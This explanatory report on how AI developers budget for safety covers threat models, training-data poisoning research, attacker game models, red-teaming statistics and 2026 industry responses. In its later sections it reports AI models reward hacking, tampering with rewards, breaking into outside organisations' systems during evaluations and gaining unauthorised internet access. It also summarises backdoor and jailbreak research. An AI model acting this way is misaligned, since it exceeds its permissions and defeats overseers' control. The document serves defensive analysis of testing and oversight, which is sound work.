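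A developer that pays reviewers a fixed amount per answer creates a similar incentive, since a quick approval earns as much as a careful check. To find out whether reviewers are checking, the developer needs enough errors to test them on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 2% of outputs are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. The example is about automated graders, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers.

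The developer could instead add known errors to the queue. Mixing 100 of them into 10,000 reviews would cost $600 at $6 each. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, this would measure their catch rate to within about 8 percentage points. Reviewers also have more reason to look for errors if they know that some have been planted and that their pay depends on finding them.

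## How does a threat model change where the money goes?

Developers can measure everyday errors by sampling outputs, but thousands of ordinary answers may show no sign of an attack. A threat model lets them measure everyday errors and deliberate harms in the same unit, usually expected dollars lost per year, and compare fact-checking with, for example, defences against someone who wants help making a weapon.

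### From a list of scenarios to a budget

The work takes five steps:

1. List the scenarios that could cause harm.
2. Trace each scenario as a chain of events that must all happen before the harm occurs.
3. Estimate how likely the whole chain is in a year and how large the loss would be.
4. Note which spending interrupts which event, and how often it would succeed.
5. Rank the options by expected loss removed per dollar.

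Tracing how outside text reaches the training data can show a developer where spending would be wasted. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text that outsiders add to web pages ends up in training data. Public comments appeared on 3.4% of the sampled pages. Standard software kept 71.9% of the test comments when it extracted the text of a page, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the usual filters. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that comments added by outsiders would reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages. Text in online advertisements was lost during extraction, so a developer with a similar process has little reason to pay for screening it. For comments, a filter that let through half as many of these pages would halve the 0.13% estimate.

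Suppose a developer has $1 million to spend this year on three options that cost $500,000 each: source auditing, fact-checking, and misuse safeguards such as output classifiers and account monitoring. Source auditing, a form of data curation, checks where training documents come from and who could have altered them. The developer expects to lose $4 million a year from factual errors, $1 million from documents planted in its training data, and $5 million from severe misuse (a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion loss). All the figures are invented.

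| Option | Share of factual errors removed | Share of planted-document losses removed | Share of misuse losses removed | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source auditing | 10% | 60% | 0% | $1.0 million | $2.00 |
| Fact-checking | 40% | 0% | 0% | $1.6 million | $3.20 |
| Misuse safeguards | 0% | 0% | 30% | $1.5 million | $3.00 |

The developer should buy fact-checking and misuse safeguards, which together avoid $3.1 million in losses. If it had considered only factual errors, it would have seen no reason to buy misuse safeguards, and source auditing would have seemed to avoid only $400,000 in losses at a cost of $500,000. With all three scenarios included, even source auditing is worth more than it costs, which is a reason to increase the budget.

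### How much depends on the 0.5%

Misuse safeguards would prevent 30% of a $1 billion loss, so their expected benefit is $300 million multiplied by the chance that the loss occurs. This exceeds the $1 million expected from source auditing only if that chance is above about 0.33%. At 0.3%, the safeguards' expected benefit is $900,000, and the second $500,000 should go to source auditing instead. Fact-checking should still be funded whatever the chance of misuse.

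The break-even point also depends on overlap, because source auditing and fact-checking address some of the same errors. If the two work independently, adding source auditing to fact-checking avoids $840,000 instead of $1 million, and the break-even chance falls to 0.28%. With that overlap, the break-even chance rises to 0.42% if misuse safeguards stop only 20% of the harm instead of 30%.

No developer can distinguish these probabilities by waiting to see whether an event occurs. A 0.5% yearly chance means one event every 200 years on average, and a 0.33% chance means one every 300. The probability of ten years without an event is 95% in the first case and 97% in the second. Half of the budget therefore depends on an estimate that the developer's own experience can hardly improve.

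### What planted documents do to the estimate

Research can change the estimates faster than experience does. Earlier studies of planted training data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. This would make larger models harder to attack, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as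 the smallest.

This changes which kind of auditing is worth paying for. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, that is about 260 million documents, and an auditor who reads 10,000 of them at random has only about a 1% chance of seeing any of the attacker's 250. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the documents, the same sample would contain about ten of them. An audit therefore has to focus on who can write to each source, or use software that can search all the text. Ordinary tests of the finished model are a poor substitute because the model behaves normally until someone enters the trigger phrase.

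The result doesn't apply to every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that general loss of quality grew with the share of bad text. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything probably needs more bad text as the training set grows, and random sampling has a better chance of finding it.

Later work gives reasons to both lower and raise the estimated loss. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave the models ordinary post-training. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text weakened a planted behaviour. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether planted text can make an AI agent take a harmful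 action, where earlier studies looked only at what chatbots write. Such an attack could cause a much larger loss.

An audit that searches the training data for strange phrases may miss planted text, because *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites evidence that the triggering phrase need not appear in the data at all. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) argues that planted data can survive defences that work on the data itself. Some curation that developers do for other reasons may help. In tests by Graf and colleagues, having a language model rewrite web text removed the planted signal from gibberish-style attacks, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences that developers can use during or after training, such as looking for signs of planted behaviour in the finished model.

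Suppose the developer in the example doubles its estimate of the expected loss from planted documents to $2 million. Source auditing then avoids $1.6 million on its own, more than misuse safeguards do. After allowing for overlap, the three possible pairs of options all avoid between $3.0 million and $3.1 million, so the developer has little reason to prefer one. But if auditing prevents only 30% of the harm from planted documents instead of 60%, it avoids $1 million, the same as before the estimate doubled. Evidence that an attack is easier than expected therefore justifies more spending on a defence only if the defence works against that attack.

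### When attackers respond to the spending

The calculations so far treat the chance of an attack as fixed. That works for floods, because a river doesn't respond to a dyke, but an attacker may give up, try harder or look for another way in.

A Stackelberg game is a model in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds after seeing it. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, a working paper, apply this to a developer that spends money on finding flaws before attackers do and on repairing the damage faster when it fails. If the attacker makes an effort a and finds flaws at a rate of r per unit of effort, while the developer finds and fixes them at a rate m, then

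chance of a breach = ra ÷ (ra + m)

A breach lasts 1 ÷ μ on average, where μ is the speed of repair. The attacker gains v for each unit of time that the breach lasts and pays c for each unit of effort, so its expected profit is

(v ÷ μ) × ra ÷ (ra + m) − ca

When the attacker chooses the most profitable effort, the result is

chance of a breach = 1 − √(mμ ÷ θ), where θ = vr ÷ c

If mμ is at least θ, attacking isn't worthwhile, so the attacker makes no effort. The table compares this with a forecast that assumes the attacker's effort never changes. In the table, r, c, μ and the initial m are all 1.

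| Chance of a breach | Attacker gains 4 | Attacker gains 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before new spending | 50% | 75% |
| Developer finds flaws twice as fast, effort unchanged | 33% | 60% |
| Developer finds flaws twice as fast, attacker responds | 29% | 65% |
| Developer finds flaws four times as fast, effort unchanged | 20% | 43% |
| Developer finds flaws four times as fast, attacker responds | 0% | 50% |

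The forecast that assumes the attacker's effort is fixed misjudges how much defensive spending helps. If the attacker has little to gain, the forecast underestimates the benefit, because the attacker puts in less effort as spending rises. If the attacker has a lot to gain, the forecast overestimates the benefit, because the attacker responds by working harder.

A developer who relies on a fixed forecast will also undervalue repair. Doubling repair speed lowers the chance of a breach as much as doubling the speed of finding flaws, because a short breach is worth less to the attacker. Doubling repair speed also halves the length of any breach that still occurs. If the two improvements cost the same, the developer should fund faster repair first.

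Stopping every attack may cost too much. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the attacker gains 4, a breach costs the developer 8 per unit of time, and each added unit of speed costs 1.5 for finding flaws and 2 for repair. Without new spending, the expected loss is 4.0. The cheapest way to make the attacker give up costs about 3.4. Under the best plan, the developer spends about 1.4, nearly all of it on repair, and accepts a one-in-three chance of a breach, so spending and expected loss together come to about 3.0.

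These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted the model to real attacks. The modelled attacker can see the defences, cares about profit and chooses only how hard to search, so can't switch to another developer's AI. A real attacker intent on mass murder might not stop when the attack becomes unprofitable. The model also fits open-weight releases badly, because the developer can't repair downloaded copies and depends more on earlier work such as filtering hazardous training data.

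### Where the probabilities come from

Since few developers have relevant experience of severe misuse, they have to ask experts. SaferAI, a French research organisation, published the most detailed attempt so far in two reports. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has the form

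yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 attackers each made 20 attempts a year, succeeded 5% of the time and caused $50,000 of damage per success, they would cause $5 million of losses a year. If AI raised each of those four numbers by half, the losses would grow about fivefold, to $25 million. If each number could be three times too high or too low, and the errors were independent, the estimate of yearly losses could be about nine times too high or too low.

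The researchers first estimated each number without AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. They then described the hardest task an AI system could complete on a cybersecurity test and asked experts how access to that system would change the estimates. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. Finally, a program repeatedly drew values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for the yearly loss.

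The process takes a lot of scarce expert time. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On ransomware, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ more than tenfold.

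Murray, Quarks and colleagues consider their models useful for setting priorities but advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, so a developer would have to add its own estimate of how much harm safeguards prevent, such as the 30% in the example.

Biological misuse is harder to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, while experts on biological weapons have very little. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

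In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell by about two-thirds, to 0.4%, with protections against jailbreaks and a legal requirement for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. An AI developer can pay for only the first of these safeguards, and the estimate doesn't separate their effects.

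A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about the chance in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. These forecasts cover the whole world and include accidents, so they don't describe one developer's risk. But if the developer in the example were equally unsure about its own risk, its misuse safeguards could avoid anything from $15,000 to $3 million a year.

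New evidence can narrow the range. The same people predicted the results of a trial that tested whether language models available in mid-2025 helped 153 novices with laboratory work. Their median prediction was that 27% of those with model access would complete three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, the group agreed more closely, and the median risk fell to 0.2%. Forecasters have also underestimated AI. Most participants in the earlier study expected it to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

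### The case for thresholds

Many developers avoid these estimates by setting capability thresholds. If tests show that a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, for example, the developer has to add specified safeguards.

There are good reasons to prefer such a rule. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on AI-related biorisk was at an early stage and often speculative, so a probability derived from it may look far more exact than it is. A manager who wants to avoid paying for safeguards could lower a guess from 0.5% to 0.3%, and nobody could prove the new figure wrong. A test result is harder to argue with, although a developer can still choose an easy test. Expected losses can also be a poor guide to disasters, because a company might survive losing $5 million every year but go bankrupt after losing $1 billion once.

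Murray, Quarks and colleagues reply that thresholds measure what a model can do instead of the risk it creates, so thresholds can't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether it is enough. Numerical forecasts are also easier to prove wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that people can compare a forecast of a tenfold rise in damages with later losses, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is hard to disprove. They point to American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But aviation has far more operating experience to learn from, so the comparison supports the aim of quantifying risk better than it supports today's estimates for AI.

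Thresholds also don't determine how to divide a limited budget. A developer that can afford only two of three necessary defences still has to choose which two to fund. If it chose source auditing over misuse safeguards in the example, it would be acting as if the chance of misuse were below about 0.33%, even if no one had written that number down.

A rough estimate is often enough to decide where the money goes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a proposal to sort probabilities into bands, each spanning about a factor of ten. The developer should buy misuse safeguards if it is confident that the chance of severe misuse is between 1% and 10%, and source auditing if it is confident that the chance is between 0.01% and 0.1%. Only the band from 0.1% to 1% leaves the decision open, in which case the developer may do better to pay for more testing before it commits the second $500,000.

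## How much red-teaming and safety testing is enough?

More testing is worth paying for only if the results could change what the developer does. If a company would release its model unchanged whatever the testers found, it would do better to save the money.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cost $20 million after release. A red-teaming exercise costs $500,000 and finds the flaw, if there is one, 70% of the time. The repair costs $2 million, so finding the flaw saves $18 million. The expected net gain from the exercise is

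0.10 × 0.70 × $18 million − $0.5 million = $760,000

The exercise breaks even at a detection rate of about 28%. False alarms also reduce the gain. If the testers wrongly report a flaw in 10% of sound models, and the developer pays for a repair each time, the gain falls by $180,000 to $580,000.

When the risk is higher, repairing at once can be better than testing first. For example, a developer might face a 25% chance of a flaw that it can repair without knowing the details, perhaps by adding a general safeguard. Repairing at once costs $2 million and avoids $5 million of expected loss, for a net gain of $3 million. Testing first, and repairing only if the testers find something, has a net gain of $2.65 million.

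The repair may also delay the release. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $185 million a day. If the delay lost 1% of that, each day would cost $1.85 million, and with the original 10% risk the test would be worth its price only if the repair took less than six days. Once the testers had found the flaw, however, the developer would already have spent the $500,000, and a delay of up to nine days would still cost less than releasing the flawed model.

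### What a clean result shows

Often the testers find nothing. If each trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but a model that failed 0.1% of the time would fail 10,000 times in 10 million uses. To rule out more than ten failures in 10 million uses, the developer would need 3 million clean trials. Grading them would cost about $19,500 at the earlier price of 0.65 cents per automated grade, or $18 million at $6 per physician's review. Automated graders also miss some failures, and if a grader misses a fifth of them, the limit after 3,000 clean trials rises from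 0.1% to 0.125%.

Red-team trials are seldom independent, because testers tend to try many versions of one idea. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 ideas, each worded in 30 ways. If every wording of an idea gets the same result, the developer has only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3%. If the correlation between wordings is only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and the limit is 0.39%.

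Testers choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble, so the failure rate in tests usually overstates the rate in ordinary use. But it can understate the danger from a determined attacker, who has more time and can keep trying. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

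A model may also behave differently if the test looks artificial. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* have tried to measure how artificial coding tests look with a "realism win rate", which is based on how easily a judge can tell transcripts of automated tests from those of real use.

Even a large set of trials can contain only a few serious failures. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs in July 2026 and found that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems. If each break-in happened in a single run, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have needed to sample about 89,000 runs.

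Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before July, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar points out that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Having software review all 141,000 transcripts would have cost $141,000 even at $1 each.

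### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Random trials are an inefficient way to find failures that occur only in unusual circumstances. Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts in one narrow category, which makes up one in 10,000 of all prompts. On average, this would cause two failures per million prompts, or 20 per 10 million. A developer would need about 1.5 million random trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these failures, but only about 150 trials within the category.

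A developer first has to find the kinds of request that reliably make a model act out of character. One approach, which Anthropic researchers call "abstractive red-teaming", searches for descriptions of these kinds of request rather than for individual prompts. The developer can then estimate how common such requests are in real traffic, but the estimate covers only the categories that the search has found.

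Developers can also calculate how likely a model is to give a particular harmful answer, even if it never does so during the test, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the highest such probability is one in a million among 100 test prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If the pattern continued, the worst of a million prompts would produce the harmful answer about once in 100 attempts.

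This kind of forecast needs far fewer trials than waiting for an actual failure, but it assumes the pattern continues well beyond the data. It also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, which is reasonable for patients asking about medicines but much less so for attackers.

### When to stop

One rule is to stop when the next test would cost more than it is expected to save. In the opening example, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 3.2%:

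0.10 × 0.30 ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) = 0.032

A second test of the same quality would save about $406,000 on average and cost $500,000, so the developer should stop after the first. If the second team used the same methods as the first and tended to miss the same flaws, its test would save even less. A team that looked for a different kind of flaw could still be worth hiring.

A developer can instead set an acceptable failure rate and decide in advance how many trials to run. If the standard is 0.1%, it might require 3,000 trials with no failures and stop at the first failure. A model that fails 1% of the time would fail after about 100 trials on average, so the developer would usually avoid running most of the 3,000. But the developer can't stop after 1,000 clean trials and claim to have met the standard, because those trials only support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate.

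This rule often rejects good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure in about 4,750 trials gives the same confidence and raises the model's chance of passing to about 31%. After fixing a model, the developer has to restart the count with new prompts, since repeating the old ones only shows that the model now handles those.

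For red-teaming, where the aim is to discover new kinds of attack, a developer can track how often the testers are repeating themselves. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind at

kinds of attack seen exactly once ÷ all successful attacks

Suppose testers spend 400 hours and find 40 successful attacks, including four that are each the only one of their kind. The next successful attack has about a 10% chance of being a new kind. At ten hours per successful attack, finding a new kind takes about 100 hours, which costs $12,000 at $120 an hour. The developer should continue testing if learning about another kind of attack is worth more than that.

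Such an estimate covers only what these testers would find if they kept working the same way. Outsiders may still find attacks that the testers missed, as happened with Anthropic's earlier classifiers. More recently, Anthropic built an automated attacker that outperformed its human testers on many tasks, so when testers stop finding new attacks, they may only have run out of ideas.

### What testing costs

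Expert hours are the easiest cost to find. 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report based on Anthropic's technical post, compares the company's automated attacker, Anvil, with a bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws. The bounty tested a classifier that blocks dangerous biology. Testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others. At $120 an hour, that is about $51,600 of labour for one severe finding, but bounties pay for results, so Anthropic may have paid more or less.

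Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than people did in 23 of 24 biology comparisons and matched them in the other. In cybersecurity, it got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and 3.5 hours each time. When testing for leaks of a model's private reasoning, it made its first substantial finding after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts. These are Anthropic's own results, and the request counts leave out the computing power that Anvil, which is built on Claude, needs to plan its attacks.

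Anthropic aimed to have an automated system match the combined findings of hundreds of bounty participants by January 2027. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties held between April and September (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). If the results hold up elsewhere, the cheapest plan may be to run automated attacks on every version of a model and save expert hours for attacks that the software can't yet devise.

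Developers rarely publish the computing cost of a large evaluation. At an invented price of $5 per run, Anthropic's 141,000 runs would have cost $705,000. Monitoring can cost much more. After July, OpenAI began to monitor more of its models' actions during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. At that rate, monitoring models that cost $100 million to run would cost another $20 million. The overhead for Anthropic's newer output classifiers was about 0.83%, by the earlier estimate. OpenAI's overhead is higher partly because its system checks every token and sends suspicious activity to increasingly powerful automated investigators.

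Outside evaluators' budgets are harder to interpret because some of the money comes from donors. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. One METR study of Anthropic used data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks. Six people working full-time for that long would cost about $317,000 at $120 an hour, and little of this would appear in a developer's accounts.

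Time often limits safety testing more than money does. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, and announced 25 days later, on 1 September, that the safeguards were good enough for release. That was too short for a seven-week bounty, but long enough for Anvil to repeat its slowest cybersecurity test more than 150 times.

### From a finding to a remedy

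When testing reveals a problem, a developer can remove training material, add training examples, check outputs, delay the release or combine these. As with hazard filtering, the cheapest choice depends partly on how much people will use the model. A developer can usually start checking outputs sooner than it can retrain the model, so it may check them temporarily even if retraining is cheaper in the long run.

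Anthropic's post-mortem of 31 August 2026 reports that in February the company saw signs that a version of Claude called Mythos Preview was reward hacking, that is, earning high scores in training without doing the assigned task. The company discarded three days of training and returned to an earlier copy of the model. It also changed the training environments (the simulated tasks on which the model practises), which is a form of data curation.

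| Finding | Remedy | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview learned to game its rewards | Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks | Data curation and delay |
| Over 10% of Anthropic's training environments had faults | Anthropic withdrew each one until it was fixed | Data curation |
| Claude models went beyond the limits of cybersecurity tests | Anthropic added a classifier that blocks such actions, ends the task and alerts a person | Output verification |
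| Astra might have Critical hacking ability | OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release, trained it to refuse more requests and added monitoring | Post-training, output verification and delay |

To see how much faulty training environments matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model was willing to attack outside systems and tamper with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several publicly available models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This result supports spending on better environments, but it shows how serious the effect can be when bad tasks are concentrated, whereas ordinary training includes many sound tasks.

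Developers sometimes fail to act on a finding. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so the faulty tasks stayed in use for longer. OpenAI accepts in its technical report on the July incident that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. In the opening example, if the developer acts on only half of the findings, the net gain from the test falls from $760,000 to $130,000. Making sure that someone acts on the findings can therefore be worth more than improving the test.

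OpenAI reruns every jailbreak from earlier testing periods to check that its safeguards still cover them. This takes few resources because the attacks have already been found. After the July incident, OpenAI also designed a test to see whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of completing a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra in none. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of trials. Even with 100 independent trials, zero attempts by Astra would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

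Software may eventually do more of the work of fixing models, too. Anthropic had Claude train other models to improve on public tests of ten kinds of failure, including deception and breaches of privacy. But if developers use the same tests to guide training and measure improvement, the scores will probably overstate how much safer the models have become.

### Where the resources went in 2026

The largest transfer of staff that Anthropic has described began before the July incidents. In April 2026 its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reassigned some researchers and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

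At $120 an hour, two months of those engineers' time would cost about $6.3 million. Anthropic spent over 1,500 times as much on computing in the third quarter. The company may well have lost more from the features it didn't build than it spent on the salaries.

That effort did not extend far enough into evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the three break-ins occurred. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed,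 but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier.

OpenAI stopped more of its training, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and holding back its largest planned run until 28 August. It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to more secure computing environments. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no amount. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, counted Anthropic as the second leading developer to disclose a pause over such incidents.

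Despite the safeguards OpenAI added in August, a research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings, and OpenAI then made repairs and tightened limits on network access. Training resumed on 1 October. Meanwhile, OpenAI halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its unauthorised behaviour. The earlier Astra had done well on tests for such behaviour, which shows that good results for one version are weak evidence about the next.

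Two outside reviewers, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Both companies have since given outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and internal tools, and can publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with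 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will carry out two separate assessments at OpenAI. Because METR is small and works for both developers, a shortage of qualified people may limit outside testing before a shortage of money does.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It also began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, about 2% of the roughly 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training each model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using it for research that makes later models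 more capable. That is ample time for automated attacks, though too short for another seven-week bounty.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the postponement and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before it began training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that developers should slow down enough to build AI safely, though he thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

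## Do developers' incentives lead them to spend enough?

A developer can choose the cheapest plan for itself and still spend too little for society, because other people bear some of the harm. In the earlier cost model, suppose an escaped error does $20 of harm but costs the developer only $2 in refunds and lost customers. If the developer can sort outputs by risk for free, its cheapest plan is to spend $128,000 on curation and $50,000 on checking the riskiest tenth. The remaining errors do about $2.28 million of harm, 90% of it to other people. Society would be better off if the developer spent $347,000 on curation and $500,000 on checking everything, which would cut the harm to $447,000.

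The developer's plan differs from the plan that is best for society in its split as well as its total, with 72% of the money going to curation instead of 41%. Making the developer pay the full $20 for each error would remove the difference if victims could prove what had harmed them. It would work less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

Competition on speed can reduce testing even when developers bear all the harm. Suppose two developers could each spend another month testing before release, which would save each $100 million in expected losses. If both wait, each loses $20 million in sales. If only one waits, it loses $150 million in sales and its rival gains $130 million. These figures are invented, and the table shows the first developer's result in millions of dollars.

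| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | +80 | −50 |
| Developer releases now | +130 | 0 |

Each developer does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so neither tests. Both would gain $80 million from an agreement to wait. If the extra month saved more than $150 million, each would wait without an agreement. A serious incident that raises expected losses can therefore lead a developer to pause alone.

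### When other firms get the benefit

Safety spending can also fall short because part of the benefit goes to other firms. In Tsoy's model, described earlier, an AI provider's safety data helps all the competing businesses that use its AI model, but each business can buy data better suited to its own needs. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, so the provider gains from safety only through the higher fees it can negotiate.

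Suppose ten businesses each want the equivalent of 1,000 relevant examples, which cost them $20 apiece. The provider pays only $1 per example, but n of its examples replace only √n of those each business would buy. If the provider bought 10,000 examples, each business could buy 100 fewer. The provider would spend $10,000 and the businesses would save $20,000 in total, giving the industry its largest possible net saving of $10,000. But if the provider can recover only half of the businesses' savings through fees, its most profitable choice is to buy 2,500 examples, which reduces the industry's net saving to $7,500.

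The finished products are equally safe in both cases, because each business makes up the difference by buying 950 examples instead of 900. The provider's underinvestment wastes money, since ten businesses pay separately for data that the provider could have bought once. The underinvestment makes products less safe only when the provider's data is so useful that the businesses buy none of their own.

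Competing businesses, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which is a gain for that business but not for the industry. Suppose five businesses compete and the cost of accidents halves whenever safety data doubles. By Tsoy's formulas, they buy 53% more safety data than would maximise total profit if their products are moderately interchangeable (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and 91% more at 0.8.

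This doesn't mean that they buy too much for society. Tsoy also calculates "market welfare", which adds consumers' benefit from buying the products. By that measure, the same businesses buy about 3% too little at 0.5 and 9% too much at 0.8. But market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, and counting that harm would justify more safety data. As the number of competing businesses in the model grows, each also earns less and has less reason to invest.

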